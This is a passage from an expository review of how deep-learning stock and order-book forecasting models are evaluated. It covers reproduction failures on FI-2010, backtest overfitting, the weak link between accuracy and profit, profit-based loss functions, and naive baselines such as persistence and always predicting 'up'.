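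### Fifteen networks and one ten-day dataset

Researchers can search many models collectively, even if no single group does. They have competed to forecast order-book prices on FI-2010 for years, and a new design is easier to publish if it beats the old ones on the same three test days. Prata and colleagues rebuilt fifteen of these networks, thirteen leading designs from 2017–2022 and two standard ones, in a common software framework, LOBCAST. Eight of the fifteen had no published code. They trained each network from five random starting points at each of five horizons, from ten to a hundred order-book events.

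They then built two new datasets in the same format from six NASDAQ shares, including Netflix and Cisco. One covers ten trading days in July 2021 and the other covers ten in February 2022. The table gives F1 scores in percent, averaged over the horizons. The claimed scores cover only the horizons each paper reported.

| Network | Claimed, FI-2010 | Reproduced, FI-2010 | July 2021 | February 2022 |
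|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiN-CTABL | 80.1 | 82.6 | 61.2 | 59.2 |
| Axial-LOB | 82.0 | 73.4 | 59.5 | 58.6 |
| DLA | 78.7 | 73.4 | 57.7 | 56.6 |
| DeepLOB | 78.9 | 71.4 | 59.5 | 59.5 |
| CTABL | 74.3 | 69.6 | 59.7 | 58.1 |
| DeepLOB with attention | 78.8 | 67.3 | 60.1 | 58.9 |
| LSTM | 63.4 | 63.4 | 56.9 | 56.1 |
| CNN-LSTM | 47.0 | 63.2 | 57.0 | 56.8 |
| TransLOB | 87.3 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 50.4 |
| CNN1 | 57.9 | 58.1 | 57.5 | 57.1 |
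| DAIN | 66.8 | 55.6 | 55.9 | 54.1 |
| CNN2 | 45.0 | 50.5 | 55.5 | 55.8 |
| TLoNBoF | 53.0 | 49.7 | 57.3 | 54.2 |
| MLP | 51.8 | 48.0 | 55.5 | 53.1 |
| ATNBoF | 67.1 | 40.9 | 53.1 | 48.0 |
| Average | 67.5 | 61.8 | 57.6 | 55.8 |

The highest score claimed in the literature, 87.3 for TransLOB, fell to 59.4 when Prata and colleagues tested the model. Missing code and settings may explain part of such gaps, and Prata and colleagues gave four networks fewer inputs than the original papers did. Training was also fragile. About half of the runs in their search for good settings ended with an F1 of 33% or less, which is about what guessing gives.

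On the new data the best network's score fell from 82.6 to 61.2 and 59.2, but the average across all fifteen fell only from 61.8 to 57.6 and 55.8. Five of the weakest networks scored higher in 2021 than on FI-2010, and the gap between best and worst shrank from 42 points to 8. If the American market had simply been harder to forecast, the weak networks' scores should have fallen too, so this suggests that the leading designs had adapted to peculiarities of FI-2010.

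This is not a clean demonstration, though. Prata and colleagues retrained every network on the new data and searched again for good settings, because most networks did poorly with the settings that had worked on FI-2010. The drop therefore measures how well a design carries over to another dataset, which is a more forgiving test than running an old network on new prices. They also suggest that scores may have dropped because NASDAQ is a more efficient market than the Finnish one, and the class shares differ between the datasets. The old ranking was not pure luck, since the six best networks on FI-2010 were also the six best in 2021. FI-2010 has about 394,000 order-book records, so chance in the test sample could hardly produce a gap of 20 points. More likely, years of competition favoured designs that suited the five shares in FI-2010 and the way the dataset's creators had processed them.

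Prata and colleagues also simulated trading on the 2021 test days, with no fees and with trades at the mid-price. The strategy was profitable only on Netflix and Landstar, the two shares with the highest average daily returns in the period.

Later papers still report higher scores on FI-2010 than on other data. Gu and Mandic's 2026 score for DeepLOB on FI-2010 is well above the best score that Schaurecker and colleagues reported for Apple in the same year, although the labels and measures differ. DeepLOB's results on London shares outside its training set remain the best evidence that some of the signal carries over to other shares.

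### Backtests and what happened next

A direct way to measure the effect of searching is to compare strategies' backtests with their later results. *All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) does this for 888 trading algorithms that users wrote and backtested on Quantopian, a website for strategy designers, each with at least six months of later data. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The more backtests a user had run while developing an algorithm, the further its later results fell short of its backtest.

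The 2.5% is weaker evidence against the backtests than it seems, because six months is a short test. Over that period, luck alone gives a yearly Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, knowing them all would explain only 0.25/(0.25 + 2) = 11% of the variation in the later results. The link with the number of backtests is better evidence, because searching would produce it and short test periods would not. Wiecki and colleagues also found that the backtests had some predictive value. A backtest's volatility and largest fall predicted later performance better than its Sharpe ratio did, and a machine-learning model that combined many features of the backtest explained 17% of the variation on algorithms it had not seen.

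Searching seems to inflate professionals' backtests too. Alpha Architect (2018), an American asset manager, summarises a study of 215 strategies that global investment banks developed and promoted. The strategies' Sharpe ratios fell by a median of 73% from backtest to live trading. Some of that fall may come from competition instead of searching, since other traders can copy a strategy once a bank promotes it. The profits of Fischer and Krauss's LSTM similarly faded after 2000. Live contests at least rule out searching the test data, because those data do not exist when entrants submit their models.

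### Objections to strict corrections

Defenders of machine learning reply that strict corrections throw away real signals as well as false ones. Nikolopoulos's own simulations support them. In one experiment, a fraction of any large daily move carried over into the next day. The program had ten years of daily data and kept the last four for testing. When 20% of the move carried over and any move of more than one standard deviation triggered the pattern, the test detected it every time. At 10% it did so 64% of the time, and at 5%, only 16%. Most people expect patterns in daily returns to be weak. When the pattern was both weak (5%) and rare (after moves of more than three standard deviations), the detection rate was 4.8%, no better than the rate of false alarms. These rates are for the ordinary 1.96 threshold, and correcting for the search over many models would lower them further.

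The number of trials is also hard to establish. Bailey and colleagues complain that analysts and academics rarely report how many configurations they tried, and it is unclear what counts as a trial. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) gives the example of someone who adds a stop-loss rule or changes the amount of borrowing and then reruns the backtest. That is arguably a new test, but few people would record it. A researcher who takes an idea from a published paper also inherits the trials behind that paper, which nobody can count.

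Even a complete record of trials doesn't show how many were independent, because many are near-copies. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, had large language models search for trading strategies, with a hundred candidates per run, and found that a hundred recorded trials amounted to only six to eight independent ones. This difference can change the conclusion about a strategy. The strategy in the example above, with a yearly ratio of 1.5 over five years, has a DSR of 79% if the search made 100 independent attempts and 97.5% if it made seven.

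Counting independent trials by how similar their forecasts are can also understate the size of a search. Nikolopoulos tuned a tree-based model over 400 settings on pure noise. The forecasts were so alike that the usual measure gave 2.9 independent trials, which implies an expected best score of about 1.3. The best score actually averaged 2.56, about what 50 independent trials would give, and the winner looked significant in 88% of runs. Flexible models can fit noise in ways that this measure doesn't capture. Trading rules that ignore weak forecasts add to the problem, because two nearly identical forecasts can cross a threshold on different days and produce different trades.

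Gençay's main experiment built the correction into the search. The program accepted a strategy only if its Sharpe ratio beat a bar like SR₀, which it recalculated after every attempt. Of 37 searches with the bar, 36 ended without an acceptable strategy, while all 16 searches without it reported one. The chosen strategies' later Sharpe ratios were indistinguishable from zero in both groups, so the bar mainly stopped the program from reporting strategies that had scored well by luck. However, a mediocre candidate close to the average of the earlier ones lowers the bar, by about 0.7% after 50 attempts, because it reduces the spread of scores faster than it raises E(N). A program could therefore add mediocre near-copies until the bar was low enough for a particular strategy to pass. Gençay proposes either setting a minimum value for the spread or never letting the bar fall.

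Some results are too strong for a search over many models to explain. The four-layer network of Gu and colleagues had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.35 over 30 test years, which gives a test statistic of about 7.4. The best of a million independent rules without skill would be expected to reach only about 4.9. Fischer and Krauss's LSTM had a ratio of 2.34 after costs over almost 23 years, which gives a statistic of about 11. Anyone who doubts these results needs another explanation, such as trading costs, profits that faded over time or leakage. Leakage can produce very large statistics. In Nikolopoulos's simulations, a strategy with access to the next day's return scored 42 in the walk-forward test. The sceptics' argument is strongest against a yearly ratio below 1 from a few years of data, or a new network that beats older ones by a point or two on a dataset that everyone has used.

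## The case that accuracy is a poor guide to profit

A network can pass every correction for luck and still lose money. Accuracy counts how often a forecast is right, while profit also depends on how much the trader gains or loses each time:

expected return per trade = hit rate × average gain − miss rate × average loss

The miss rate is one minus the hit rate. Suppose two forecasters each make one trade a day for 100 days, with the same stake every time.

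| | Days right | Gain on each | Days wrong | Loss on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forecaster A** | 60 | 0.2% | 40 | 0.5% | 12% − 20% = −8% |
| **Forecaster B** | 45 | 1.0% | 55 | 0.5% | 45% − 27.5% = +17.5% |

Setting the formula to zero gives the break-even hit rate, which is the average loss divided by the sum of the average gain and the average loss. Without trading costs, this rate is 71% for Forecaster A and 33% for Forecaster B, and trading costs raise both.

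Ordinary training can produce a network like Forecaster A. Networks that predict labels usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label, averaged over all examples. A mistake on a quiet day counts as much as the same mistake on the day of a crash, and quiet days are far more common.

A trading rule can also raise the hit rate without any forecasting. Suppose a trader buys a share whose price moves at random, and sells as soon as it has risen by 0.2% or fallen by 0.5%. The price reaches the upper limit first in 0.5/0.7, or 71%, of trades, but the larger losses on the other trades cancel these gains on average, so the trader makes nothing before costs.

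The same accuracy is also worth different amounts in different markets. Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, took the actual daily prices of corn and soybean futures and generated forecasts that were right on a chosen share of days, picked at random. At each level of accuracy, they simulated 5,000 years of trading one 5,000-bushel contract, at a cost of $50 for each purchase and sale combined. The table shows what a year of this trading was worth, at 1988 prices, to a trader who hardly minds risk, which is close to the average profit.

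| Days forecast correctly | Corn | Soybeans |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$6,181 | −$6,280 |
| 55% | −$1,699 | $6,421 |
| 60% | $2,503 | $18,775 |
| 65% | $6,723 | $31,800 |
| 100% | $36,975 | $120,361 |

At 50% accuracy, the loss is nearly all trading costs, since random forecasts change direction on about 125 of the 250 days, which at $50 a change comes to $6,250. At 55% accuracy, the corn trader still loses money but the soybean trader makes a profit, because perfect foresight was worth about three times as much for soybeans as for corn. Dorfman and McIntosh add that the timing of correct forecasts can matter more than their number, because some periods are much more volatile than others.

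### When a small edge is enough

Accuracy is a much better guide when every bet wins or loses the same amount. Call the amount *m* and the hit rate *p*. The average return is pm − (1 − p)m, or (2p − 1)m. Every outcome is either +m or −m, so the average squared return is m², and the variance is m² − (2p − 1)²m², which simplifies to 4p(1 − p)m². Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives

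Sharpe ratio per bet = (2p − 1) / (2√(p(1 − p)))

The ratio of average return to standard deviation depends only on the hit rate, because the amount *m* cancels out. At 53% it is 0.06/0.998, or 0.060 per bet. One bet a day for 252 days multiplies that by √252, or 15.9, which gives a yearly ratio of 0.95. Spreading the money over ten independent bets a day leaves the average return unchanged and divides the standard deviation by √10, or 3.16, so the yearly ratio rises to about 3. A hit rate only slightly above 50% can therefore give a high return for its risk if the payoffs are equal and the bets are independent.

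Neither condition holds exactly. If price moves are normally distributed and the network is as likely to be right about large moves as small ones, the ratio for one bet a day falls from 0.95 to 0.76. The lack of independence matters more. Shares tend to rise and fall together, so ten "up" bets on technology companies are closer to one large bet than to ten. If the outcomes of any two bets have correlation ρ, then *N* bets are equivalent to only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ten bets and a correlation of 0.3, that is 2.7 bets, and the yearly ratio is 1.6 instead of 3. A thousand such bets would raise it to only about 1.7.

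Traders can restore some of the independence by selling short as many shares as they buy, which cancels much of the common movement. Fischer and Krauss did this with their LSTM. For 20 independent bets a day at the model's hit rate of 54.3%, the equal-payoff formula gives a yearly Sharpe ratio of 6.1, and the actual ratio was 5.83 before costs. The close match is partly chance, since real payoffs are not equal, but it shows that a few points of accuracy can be worth a lot in this kind of portfolio. Balancing purchases with short sales does not protect the trader if the edge fades in all the shares at once, as happened to their LSTM.

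### Price errors and profits

Many papers on price forecasting report the size of the errors instead of the hit rate, but error size is even less closely linked to profit. Suppose a share closes at $100 today and $101 tomorrow. A forecast of $103 is wrong by $2, but a trader who followed it would buy and make $1. A forecast of $99.50 is wrong by only $1.50, but would lead the trader to sell short and lose $1. Wei (2021) makes this objection to the usual error measures, which discard the sign of the error, in *Absolute Value Constraint*.

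Economists noticed the problem long before deep learning. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why firms buy professional forecasts when standard error measures often show that a naive model does about as well. They compared the errors with the profits from trading on the forecasts and found only very weak relationships. Dorfman and McIntosh report that, for these forecasts of US Treasury-bill rates, the correlation between error and profit was not significant, and larger errors often went with larger profits. Profit was significantly correlated with how often a forecast got the direction of a move right. The study is therefore evidence against judging forecasts by the size of their errors, but it supports judging them by direction.

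Dorfman and McIntosh compared accuracy and profit as ways of choosing between forecasters. Each quarter from 1977 to 1992, they traded hog futures on one of three forecasts: an economic model's, a time-series model's or an expert panel's. Choosing the source with the smallest squared errors over the past year earned an average of $341 a quarter, while choosing the one that had earned the most over the past year made $669. Choosing by past profit minus a penalty for risk made between $669 and $911, depending on the size of the penalty. The evidence is weak, because quarterly profits had a standard deviation of $2,000 to $2,200, which over 64 quarters gives each average a standard error of about $260. The $911 was also the best result from eight penalty sizes.

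Hsu and Tai (2020), in *Exploring the Impact of Magnitude- and Direction-based Loss Function on the Profitability*, ran a similar comparison with neural networks. They trained LSTMs and temporal convolutional networks (TCNs), whose filters use only past values, to predict the next day's closing price of gold, soybean and crude oil futures, varying the number of layers, units and other settings. A program then bought or sold five minutes before the close if the prediction was far enough from the current price, and closed the position the next day. They compared each version's profit with its R², the share of the variation in prices that its predictions explained.

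Networks that predicted prices more accurately did not reliably make more money. For the LSTMs, the correlation between R² and profit was −0.55 on gold, −0.24 on soybeans and −0.82 on oil. For the TCNs, it was 0.25, 0.20 and 0.01. Of the ten LSTMs on gold, the three most profitable had the three lowest R² values. *On the profitability and errors of predicted prices from deep learning* (2020), which covers the same networks and commodities, also found no high positive correlation.

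This is good evidence that the R² of a price forecast is useless for choosing a trading model, but weaker evidence about forecasting skill. Most of the LSTMs had an R² above 0.9, as would a model that repeated the latest price. The differences in R² mostly reflect how closely the LSTMs followed the price, not how well they predicted its next change. With only ten LSTMs per commodity, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.63 to be significant, and only the one for oil is. Hsu and Tai also chose the program's settings to maximize profit, so the profit figures partly reflect luck. Live contests such as M6 avoid that problem.

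### Predicting direction or value

If direction matters more than the size of the error, perhaps a network should be trained to predict direction. Quantpedia's *Is Machine Learning Better in Prediction of Direction or Value?* summarises a test of this by Cheng, Shang and Zhao. They forecast stock-market returns from 26 economic and technical indicators, such as dividend yields and interest rates, and trained each type of model twice, once to predict the return and once to predict only whether it would be positive.

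The direction models were more accurate in almost every comparison. Random forests were right 61.31% of the time when trained on direction and 58.78% when trained on value, while simple linear models were right 54.91% and 52.08% of the time. Most of the improvement came from predicting falls. Lasso, a linear model that sets many of its weights to zero, had an F-score of 37.80 out of 100 when trained on direction and only 1.45 when trained on value, because the value version predicted negative returns very poorly.

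Cheng, Shang and Zhao then measured the benefit to an investor who dislikes risk. Direction strategies beat value strategies of the same type in nearly all cases. When the investor put more into shares as the forecast probability of a rise increased, all models except logistic regression and the neural network did significantly better than buying and holding. Logistic regression was almost three percentage points more accurate than its value counterpart, but this gain was not enough to beat the market significantly.

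Part of the explanation may be that volatility affects the probability of a rise. If returns are roughly normal, this probability is Φ(expected return ÷ standard deviation). Suppose the expected monthly return is always 0.6%. In a calm month with a standard deviation of 3%, the probability of a rise is Φ(0.2), or 58%. In a volatile month with a standard deviation of 6%, it is Φ(0.1), or 54%. Volatile months tend to follow one another, so a model can predict these probabilities even though the expected return never changes. A trader who buys whenever a rise is more likely than a fall would buy in both months and gain nothing from the model, but one who holds less in volatile months could have a higher Sharpe ratio.

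A 50% cut-off is often wrong for trading because gains and losses can differ in size. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* argues that economists should evaluate forecasts through the decisions they serve, and illustrates this with a choice between two actions when there are two possible outcomes. A trader can expect to profit from buying only if the probability of a rise exceeds L/(G + L), where G is the gain from a rise and L the loss from a fall. If a rise would earn 0.5% and a fall would lose 1%, the probability of a rise must be more than two-thirds. Accuracy does not measure whether a network's probabilities are reliable at that level.

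### Negative R² with a positive Sharpe ratio

For returns, the out-of-sample R² measures a model's squared errors on new data against those of a forecast of zero, and for Gu and colleagues' linear regression on all 920 inputs it was negative. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, show why a model with a negative R² can still make money. Let *r* be the return and *f* the forecast, and suppose the trader takes a position equal to the forecast, so that the strategy earns f × r. Expanding the squared error gives

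average (r − f)² = average r² − 2 × average (f × r) + average f²

and therefore

R² = (2 × average (f × r) − average f²) / average r²

The first term is twice the strategy's average return, and the second measures how large its positions are. R² is negative whenever the average squared position is more than twice the average return, even if the strategy is profitable.

The simplest case is a model whose forecasts have the right sign but the wrong scale. Suppose a share's expected return is +0.1% on half of all days and −0.1% on the others, with noise of 1% standard deviation. Both models in the table correctly identify which kind of day it is.

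| | Forecasts of ±0.1% | Forecasts of ±1% |
|---|---|---|
| Average strategy return (f × r, in %²) | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Average squared position (%²) | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Out-of-sample R² | +1% | −79% |
| Accuracy | 54% | 54% |
| Yearly Sharpe ratio | 1.59 | 1.59 |

Positions ten times too large multiply the average return and its standard deviation by ten, which leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged. But R² can also be negative because the forecasts are mostly noise, which does lower the Sharpe ratio. A negative R² alone does not show whether the forecasts are too large or mostly noise.

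A low R² can also result from too little data. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) compares the R² that models achieve on new data with a statistical lower bound on how predictable the series really is.

Kelly and colleagues tested their theory on monthly US stock market returns from 1926 to 2020. They turned 15 standard predictors into as many as 12,000 new ones, each a sine or cosine of a random mixture of the originals. This amounts to a wide two-layer neural network with a random first layer, in which only the second layer is trained. In a walk-forward test, they trained the network on the 12 months before each forecast.

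With 12 features and 12 months of data, exactly one set of weights fits the data perfectly, and those weights are often enormous, so forecasts for new months are wild. With 12,000 features and the same 12 months, infinitely many sets fit perfectly, and the method picks the one with the smallest weights, which keeps the forecasts moderate. Kelly and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with the right penalty on large weights, both R² and the Sharpe ratio rise as features are added.

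Most models had an R² well below zero in the test, though heavy penalties made it slightly positive. The largest models generally had yearly Sharpe ratios above 0.4. After adjustment for holding the market, their extra return divided by its standard deviation was about 0.3 a year, with t-statistics of 2.6 to 2.9. The strategy also cut its holdings before 14 of the 15 recessions in the test.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that the strategy worked without learning anything useful from its training data. When features far outnumber months, the forecast is a weighted average of the 12 returns in the training window. Each return's weight depends mainly on how similar the predictors before that month were to their current values. With the settings of Kelly and colleagues, similarity is about exp(−2d²), where *d* is the distance between the two sets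 of predictor values. It is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.14 at a distance of 1. Predictors such as the dividend yield change slowly, so the most recent months are nearly always the most similar and get the most weight. The forecast is therefore high after recent gains, which makes this a momentum strategy. When the predictors become volatile, the distances grow and the weights shrink, so the strategy cuts its positions in turbulent times.

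Nagel tested this in three ways:

- A simple rule put steadily declining weights on the past 12 monthly returns and scaled them down when the predictors were volatile. Its positions closely resembled the network's, and it accounted for most of the network's abnormal return.
- Nagel removed most of the predictive information from the 15 predictors while keeping their slow movement and changing volatility. The strategy earned nearly the same abnormal return.
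- Nagel added an artificial component to market returns so that gains tended to reverse. The network still put positive weights on recent returns, and it lost money relative to the market.

The reversal test is the most damaging, because a model that learned from its training data should have changed its forecasts when the pattern in the data changed.

Other critics question how Kelly and colleagues measured performance. According to Nagel, Berk objects that their Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 random sets of features, so no investor could have earned them. Buncic finds that averaging the forecasts over the random sets before measuring performance removes the advantage of larger models. Kelly and Malamud reply that an average of many small models is itself a complex model. In a longer response, *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Malamud and Kelly (2025) maintain that the criticisms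 have little bearing on the theory or the empirical findings. They also discuss how complex models learn from small samples.

None of these criticisms affects the algebra of R². Nagel disputes the claim that the profit came from learned predictions, and the evidence on the 12-month version favours Nagel. The versions trained on five and ten years of data are harder to judge. Their information ratios, which measure extra return, were about 0.25, compared with about 0.3 for the 12-month version. Their positions were 90% and 87% correlated with those of the 12-month version, so they may share its momentum pattern. Nagel accepts that a longer history allows more learning, but doubts that even several decades are enough for so many possible patterns.

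The best level of model complexity is also unsettled. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) compares models that use all their features with sparse ones, which give most features a weight of zero. The sparse model had the higher Sharpe ratio when there were 2.4 million candidate features for each month of data, but not when the comparison stopped at 1,000.

### Training on profit

If neither accuracy nor squared error measures what a trader wants, the network can be trained on profit instead. It then outputs a position rather than a forecast, for example a number from −1 (fully short) to 1 (fully invested). The training procedure multiplies each position by the return that followed, optionally subtracts trading costs, and computes the average return or the Sharpe ratio of the whole series. It then adjusts the network's parameters to raise that figure. The transformer and LSTM that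 chose futures positions directly, described earlier, worked in this general way. One advantage is that the network can learn to trade less when costs are high, which no measure of forecast accuracy would encourage.

The disadvantage of training on average return is noise. Each day's influence is proportional to the size of its return, so a few extreme days can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. Suppose a network is right 53% of the time, whatever the size of the move. Its edge in accuracy takes about 1,100 days to reach two standard errors above zero. Measured by trading returns, the edge takes about 1,740 days if returns are normal, and about 2,700 if extreme days are as common as in a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a typical choice for share returns. The same data therefore contain much less evidence about profit than about accuracy, and a network trained on profit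 can more easily fit chance patterns. This changes if the network predicts large moves better than small ones, because accuracy doesn't measure that extra skill.

A simple case shows how much of a fitted Sharpe ratio disappears on new data. Suppose a trader combines *k* uncorrelated strategies, each with the same volatility, and weights them by their average returns over *T* years, which maximises the Sharpe ratio on those years. Let *S* be the best yearly ratio that anyone could get from these strategies with perfect knowledge of their true averages. Luck in the measured averages adds about k/T to the square of the fitted ratio. On new data the weights that came from luck earn nothing but still add volatility. The expected results are roughly

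ratio on the training years = √(S² + k/T)

ratio on new data = S² / √(S² + k/T)

| True best ratio | Strategies combined | Ratio on ten training years | Ratio on new data | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 50 | 2.45 | 0.41 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.12 | 0.22 | 20% |

Adding strategies improves the backtest but worsens later results. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) defines the replication ratio as the share of the backtest's Sharpe ratio that remains on new data, and finds that overfitting matters less as the true Sharpe ratio rises. *Noise Fit, Estimation Error and a Sharpe Information Criterion* (2016) uses the fitted Sharpe ratio and the number of parameters to derive an unbiased estimate of the Sharpe ratio to expect on new data. A neural network has thousands of parameters, though penalties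 and early stopping limit how freely it can use them.

One compromise keeps an ordinary objective but gives costly mistakes more weight. Guo, Qiu and Hou (2025), in *A Novel Loss Function for Deep Learning Based Daily Stock Trading System*, sort each share's next-day return into five labels from "strong sell" to "strong buy", and multiply the cross-entropy of each example by the size of the return. If a network gives the right label a probability of 20%, the cross-entropy is 1.61 whether the share falls by 5% or rises by 0.5%. After weighting, the loss on the 5% fall is ten times as large.

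They trained convolutional networks with three objectives and bought the ten highest-ranked shares each day. They also tested each network's ranking of the whole market by buying the top tenth of shares and shorting the bottom tenth. The table gives yearly Sharpe ratios.

| Training objective | Top ten, 2005–2010 | Top ten, 2019–2024 | Top minus bottom tenth, 2005–2010 | Top minus bottom tenth, 2019–2024 |
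|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.56 | 0.79 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| Cross-entropy weighted by return | 0.97 | 1.18 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Squared error | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Weighting by return beat plain cross-entropy in every column, which supports the view that accuracy is the wrong target. But squared error, which also penalises mistakes on large moves heavily, matched the new objective on the top ten shares in the earlier period and ranked the whole market better in both periods. Guo and colleagues explain that their network learns to identify shares that are about to move sharply but often fails to predict the direction, so it gives high probabilities to both "strong buy" and "strong sell". In 2019–2024, even the ten shares it ranked lowest had a Sharpe ratio of 0.79, above the market's 0.68. Much of its success may therefore have come from picking volatile shares in a rising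 market.

Hsu and Tai adjusted the squared error differently, increasing it when the predicted direction was wrong and reducing it when the direction was right. The TCNs' average profit rose by 1% on gold, 7% on soybeans and 9% on oil, but these gains were small compared with the variation between versions of the same network. The LSTMs' average profit rose by 28% on gold but fell by 29% on soybeans and 54% on oil. Using an objective closer to profit did not reliably increase profit, even when the program's settings were chosen to make the most of each forecast.

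## Baselines and class balance: what an accuracy figure must beat

Whatever objective a network trains on, its score means little without a baseline, which is the score a forecaster with no skill would get on the same data. Baselines usually come from rules that need no training: repeating the last price, always predicting the most common class, or guessing at random in proportion to how often each class occurs. Several published networks fail to beat these baselines.

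### Repeating yesterday's price

The persistence forecast for tomorrow's closing price is today's closing price. Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, compared it with linear regressions and recurrent networks on the S&P 500. They trained on data from 2006 to about September 2021 and forecast the close on each of the next 966 trading days. The models had nine inputs, including the latest close, an interest rate and a measure of expected volatility. Sitaula and Opitz trained each network 30 times from random starting points, and the table gives averages for the best version of each type. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

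| Forecast | Typical error (index points) | Average error | Correlation with the actual close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat yesterday's close | 53.16 | 0.817% | 0.9973 |
| Linear regression | 54.63 | 0.864% | 0.9971 |
| LSTM | 54.06 | 0.843% | 0.9972 |
| Simple recurrent network | 53.97 | 0.837% | 0.9972 |

No model beat persistence, yet every row would look excellent on its own. The correlations are high because the index varied much more over four years than it does in a day. A typical daily move was 53 points, while the correlation implies that the index's level had a standard deviation of about 720 points. Persistence therefore fails to explain only about (53/720)², or 0.5%, of the variation in the level. Any series that drifts like this gives a similar figure, so a correlation of 0.997 is not evidence of skill. Persistence also gives a trader no signal to buy or sell, because it always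 forecasts zero change.

Sitaula and Opitz also averaged ten LSTMs into one forecast and compared it with persistence using the Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the average daily difference between two forecasts' squared errors is larger than chance would produce. Persistence had a slightly lower average error, with a p-value of 0.18. They conclude that 966 days are too few to tell which forecast is better, so the result does not show that the two are equally good.

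Sitaula and Opitz attribute the better results in other papers to three habits. Some researchers smooth the test prices before measuring errors against them, some leave out the persistence baseline, and some report only the best of many training runs. They estimate that the three together can reduce the reported error from about 55 points to 34. Reporting only the best run would have been enough to make their own single-layer recurrent networks appear to beat persistence, because the luckiest of 180 runs had an error of 52.99, just below the baseline's.

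A chart can mislead in the same way. In *Stock price forecasting with Deep Learning*, Moudiki plotted persistence forecasts for seven indices and shares. Each forecast line is the price line shifted by a day, so it lies almost on top of the price. Moudiki then counted how often the two lines moved in the same direction, which tests the prediction that each day will repeat the previous day's direction. They did so on only 44% to 49% of days.

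In *Comparing Traditional Time Series Models and Deep Learning Approaches*, Liu found the same contrast on Apple shares. Seven models' price forecasts had correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 with the actual price. An LSTM had a higher correlation than ARIMA, a standard statistical model, even though its typical error was nearly twice as large ($12.89 against $6.96). This can happen because a forecast that is consistently too high or too low can still correlate strongly with the price. When Liu forecast returns instead, the correlations were near zero and the hit rates were 50% to 56%. Liu does not report how often Apple rose in the test period, so a reader cannot tell whether 56% beats always predicting "up".

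### Always answering "up"

Always predicting "up" is right more than 50% of the time on most stock indices, because they rise in the long run. Suppose an index's daily returns are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0.04% and a standard deviation of 1%. The index then rises on Φ(0.04), or 51.6%, of days. Over longer periods, the mean return grows faster than the standard deviation, so the index rises in about 59% of 30-day periods and 74% of years. In Chen's test on the S&P 500 fund, the best model was right on only about two more days in 800 than the "up" rule.

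At long horizons, the baseline alone can score almost as high as the model. *A Hybrid LSTM–XGBoost Framework for Multi-Horizon Stock Return Prediction* (Mostafa, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) feeds an LSTM's summary of the past 60 days into XGBoost, a tree-based model, to forecast the returns of 14 large US companies.

| Horizon (trading days) | Accuracy of the hybrid model | Accuracy of always "up" | Difference (points) |
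|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 57.0% | 59.9% | −2.9 |
| 90 | 64.4% | 72.4% | −8.0 |
| 252 | 84.9% | 91.2% | −6.3 |
| 365 | 97.6% | 97.8% | −0.2 |

Mostafa and colleagues deserve credit for reporting the baseline, without which 97.6% would look extraordinary. The sample behind that figure is also small. The data run from 2010 to mid-2016, and the test set is the last 15%, or roughly 240 trading days for each share. That is shorter than the longest horizon, so any two of a share's 365-day returns overlap, and the test covers little more than one rising market.

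Their other results show how easily a network can end up making the same prediction every time. At 30 days, the LSTM on its own was right 40.1% of the time, exactly what always predicting "down" would score when 59.9% of returns are positive. On 12 of the 14 shares, the accuracies of the LSTM and XGBoost, each used on its own, add up to exactly 100%. The simplest explanation is that one model always predicted "down" and the other always predicted "up".

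Fischer and Krauss avoided class imbalance by forecasting whether each share's return would beat the median share's, which keeps the baseline at 50% in both rising and falling markets.

### Class balance in order-book data

In order-book forecasting, the most common class is often "stable", and its share depends on the horizon. The first columns below give the class shares that Prata and colleagues report for FI-2010. The other columns are calculated from those shares.

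| Horizon (events) | Up | Stable | Down | Most common answer: accuracy | Most common answer: macro F1 | Random guess in proportion: accuracy | Random guess in proportion: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 63% | 19% | 63% | 0.26 | 47% | 0.33 |
| 50 | 32% | 35% | 33% | 35% | 0.17 | 33% | 0.33 |
| 100 | 37% | 25% | 38% | 38% | 0.18 | 34% | 0.33 |

At a horizon of ten events, a rule that always answers "stable" has a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 1 on that label, so its F1 there is 2 × 0.63/1.63 = 0.77. Its F1 on the other two labels is zero, so its macro F1 is 0.77/3, or 0.26. Guessing at random in proportion to each label's share gives an expected precision and recall on each label equal to that share. The three shares add up to 1, so the macro F1 of random guessing is always about a third, which makes macro F1 easier than accuracy to compare across horizons.

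On this dataset, DeepLOB improves more on the constant rule at fifty events than at ten, even though its accuracy falls from 84.5% to 80.5%. It makes about 58% fewer mistakes than that rule at ten events and about 70% fewer at fifty. These percentages are rough because they rely on class shares for the whole dataset, while DeepLOB's test covered only the last three days. The more distant future is unlikely to be easier to forecast, so the larger improvement more likely comes from how the dataset's creators smoothed the labels.

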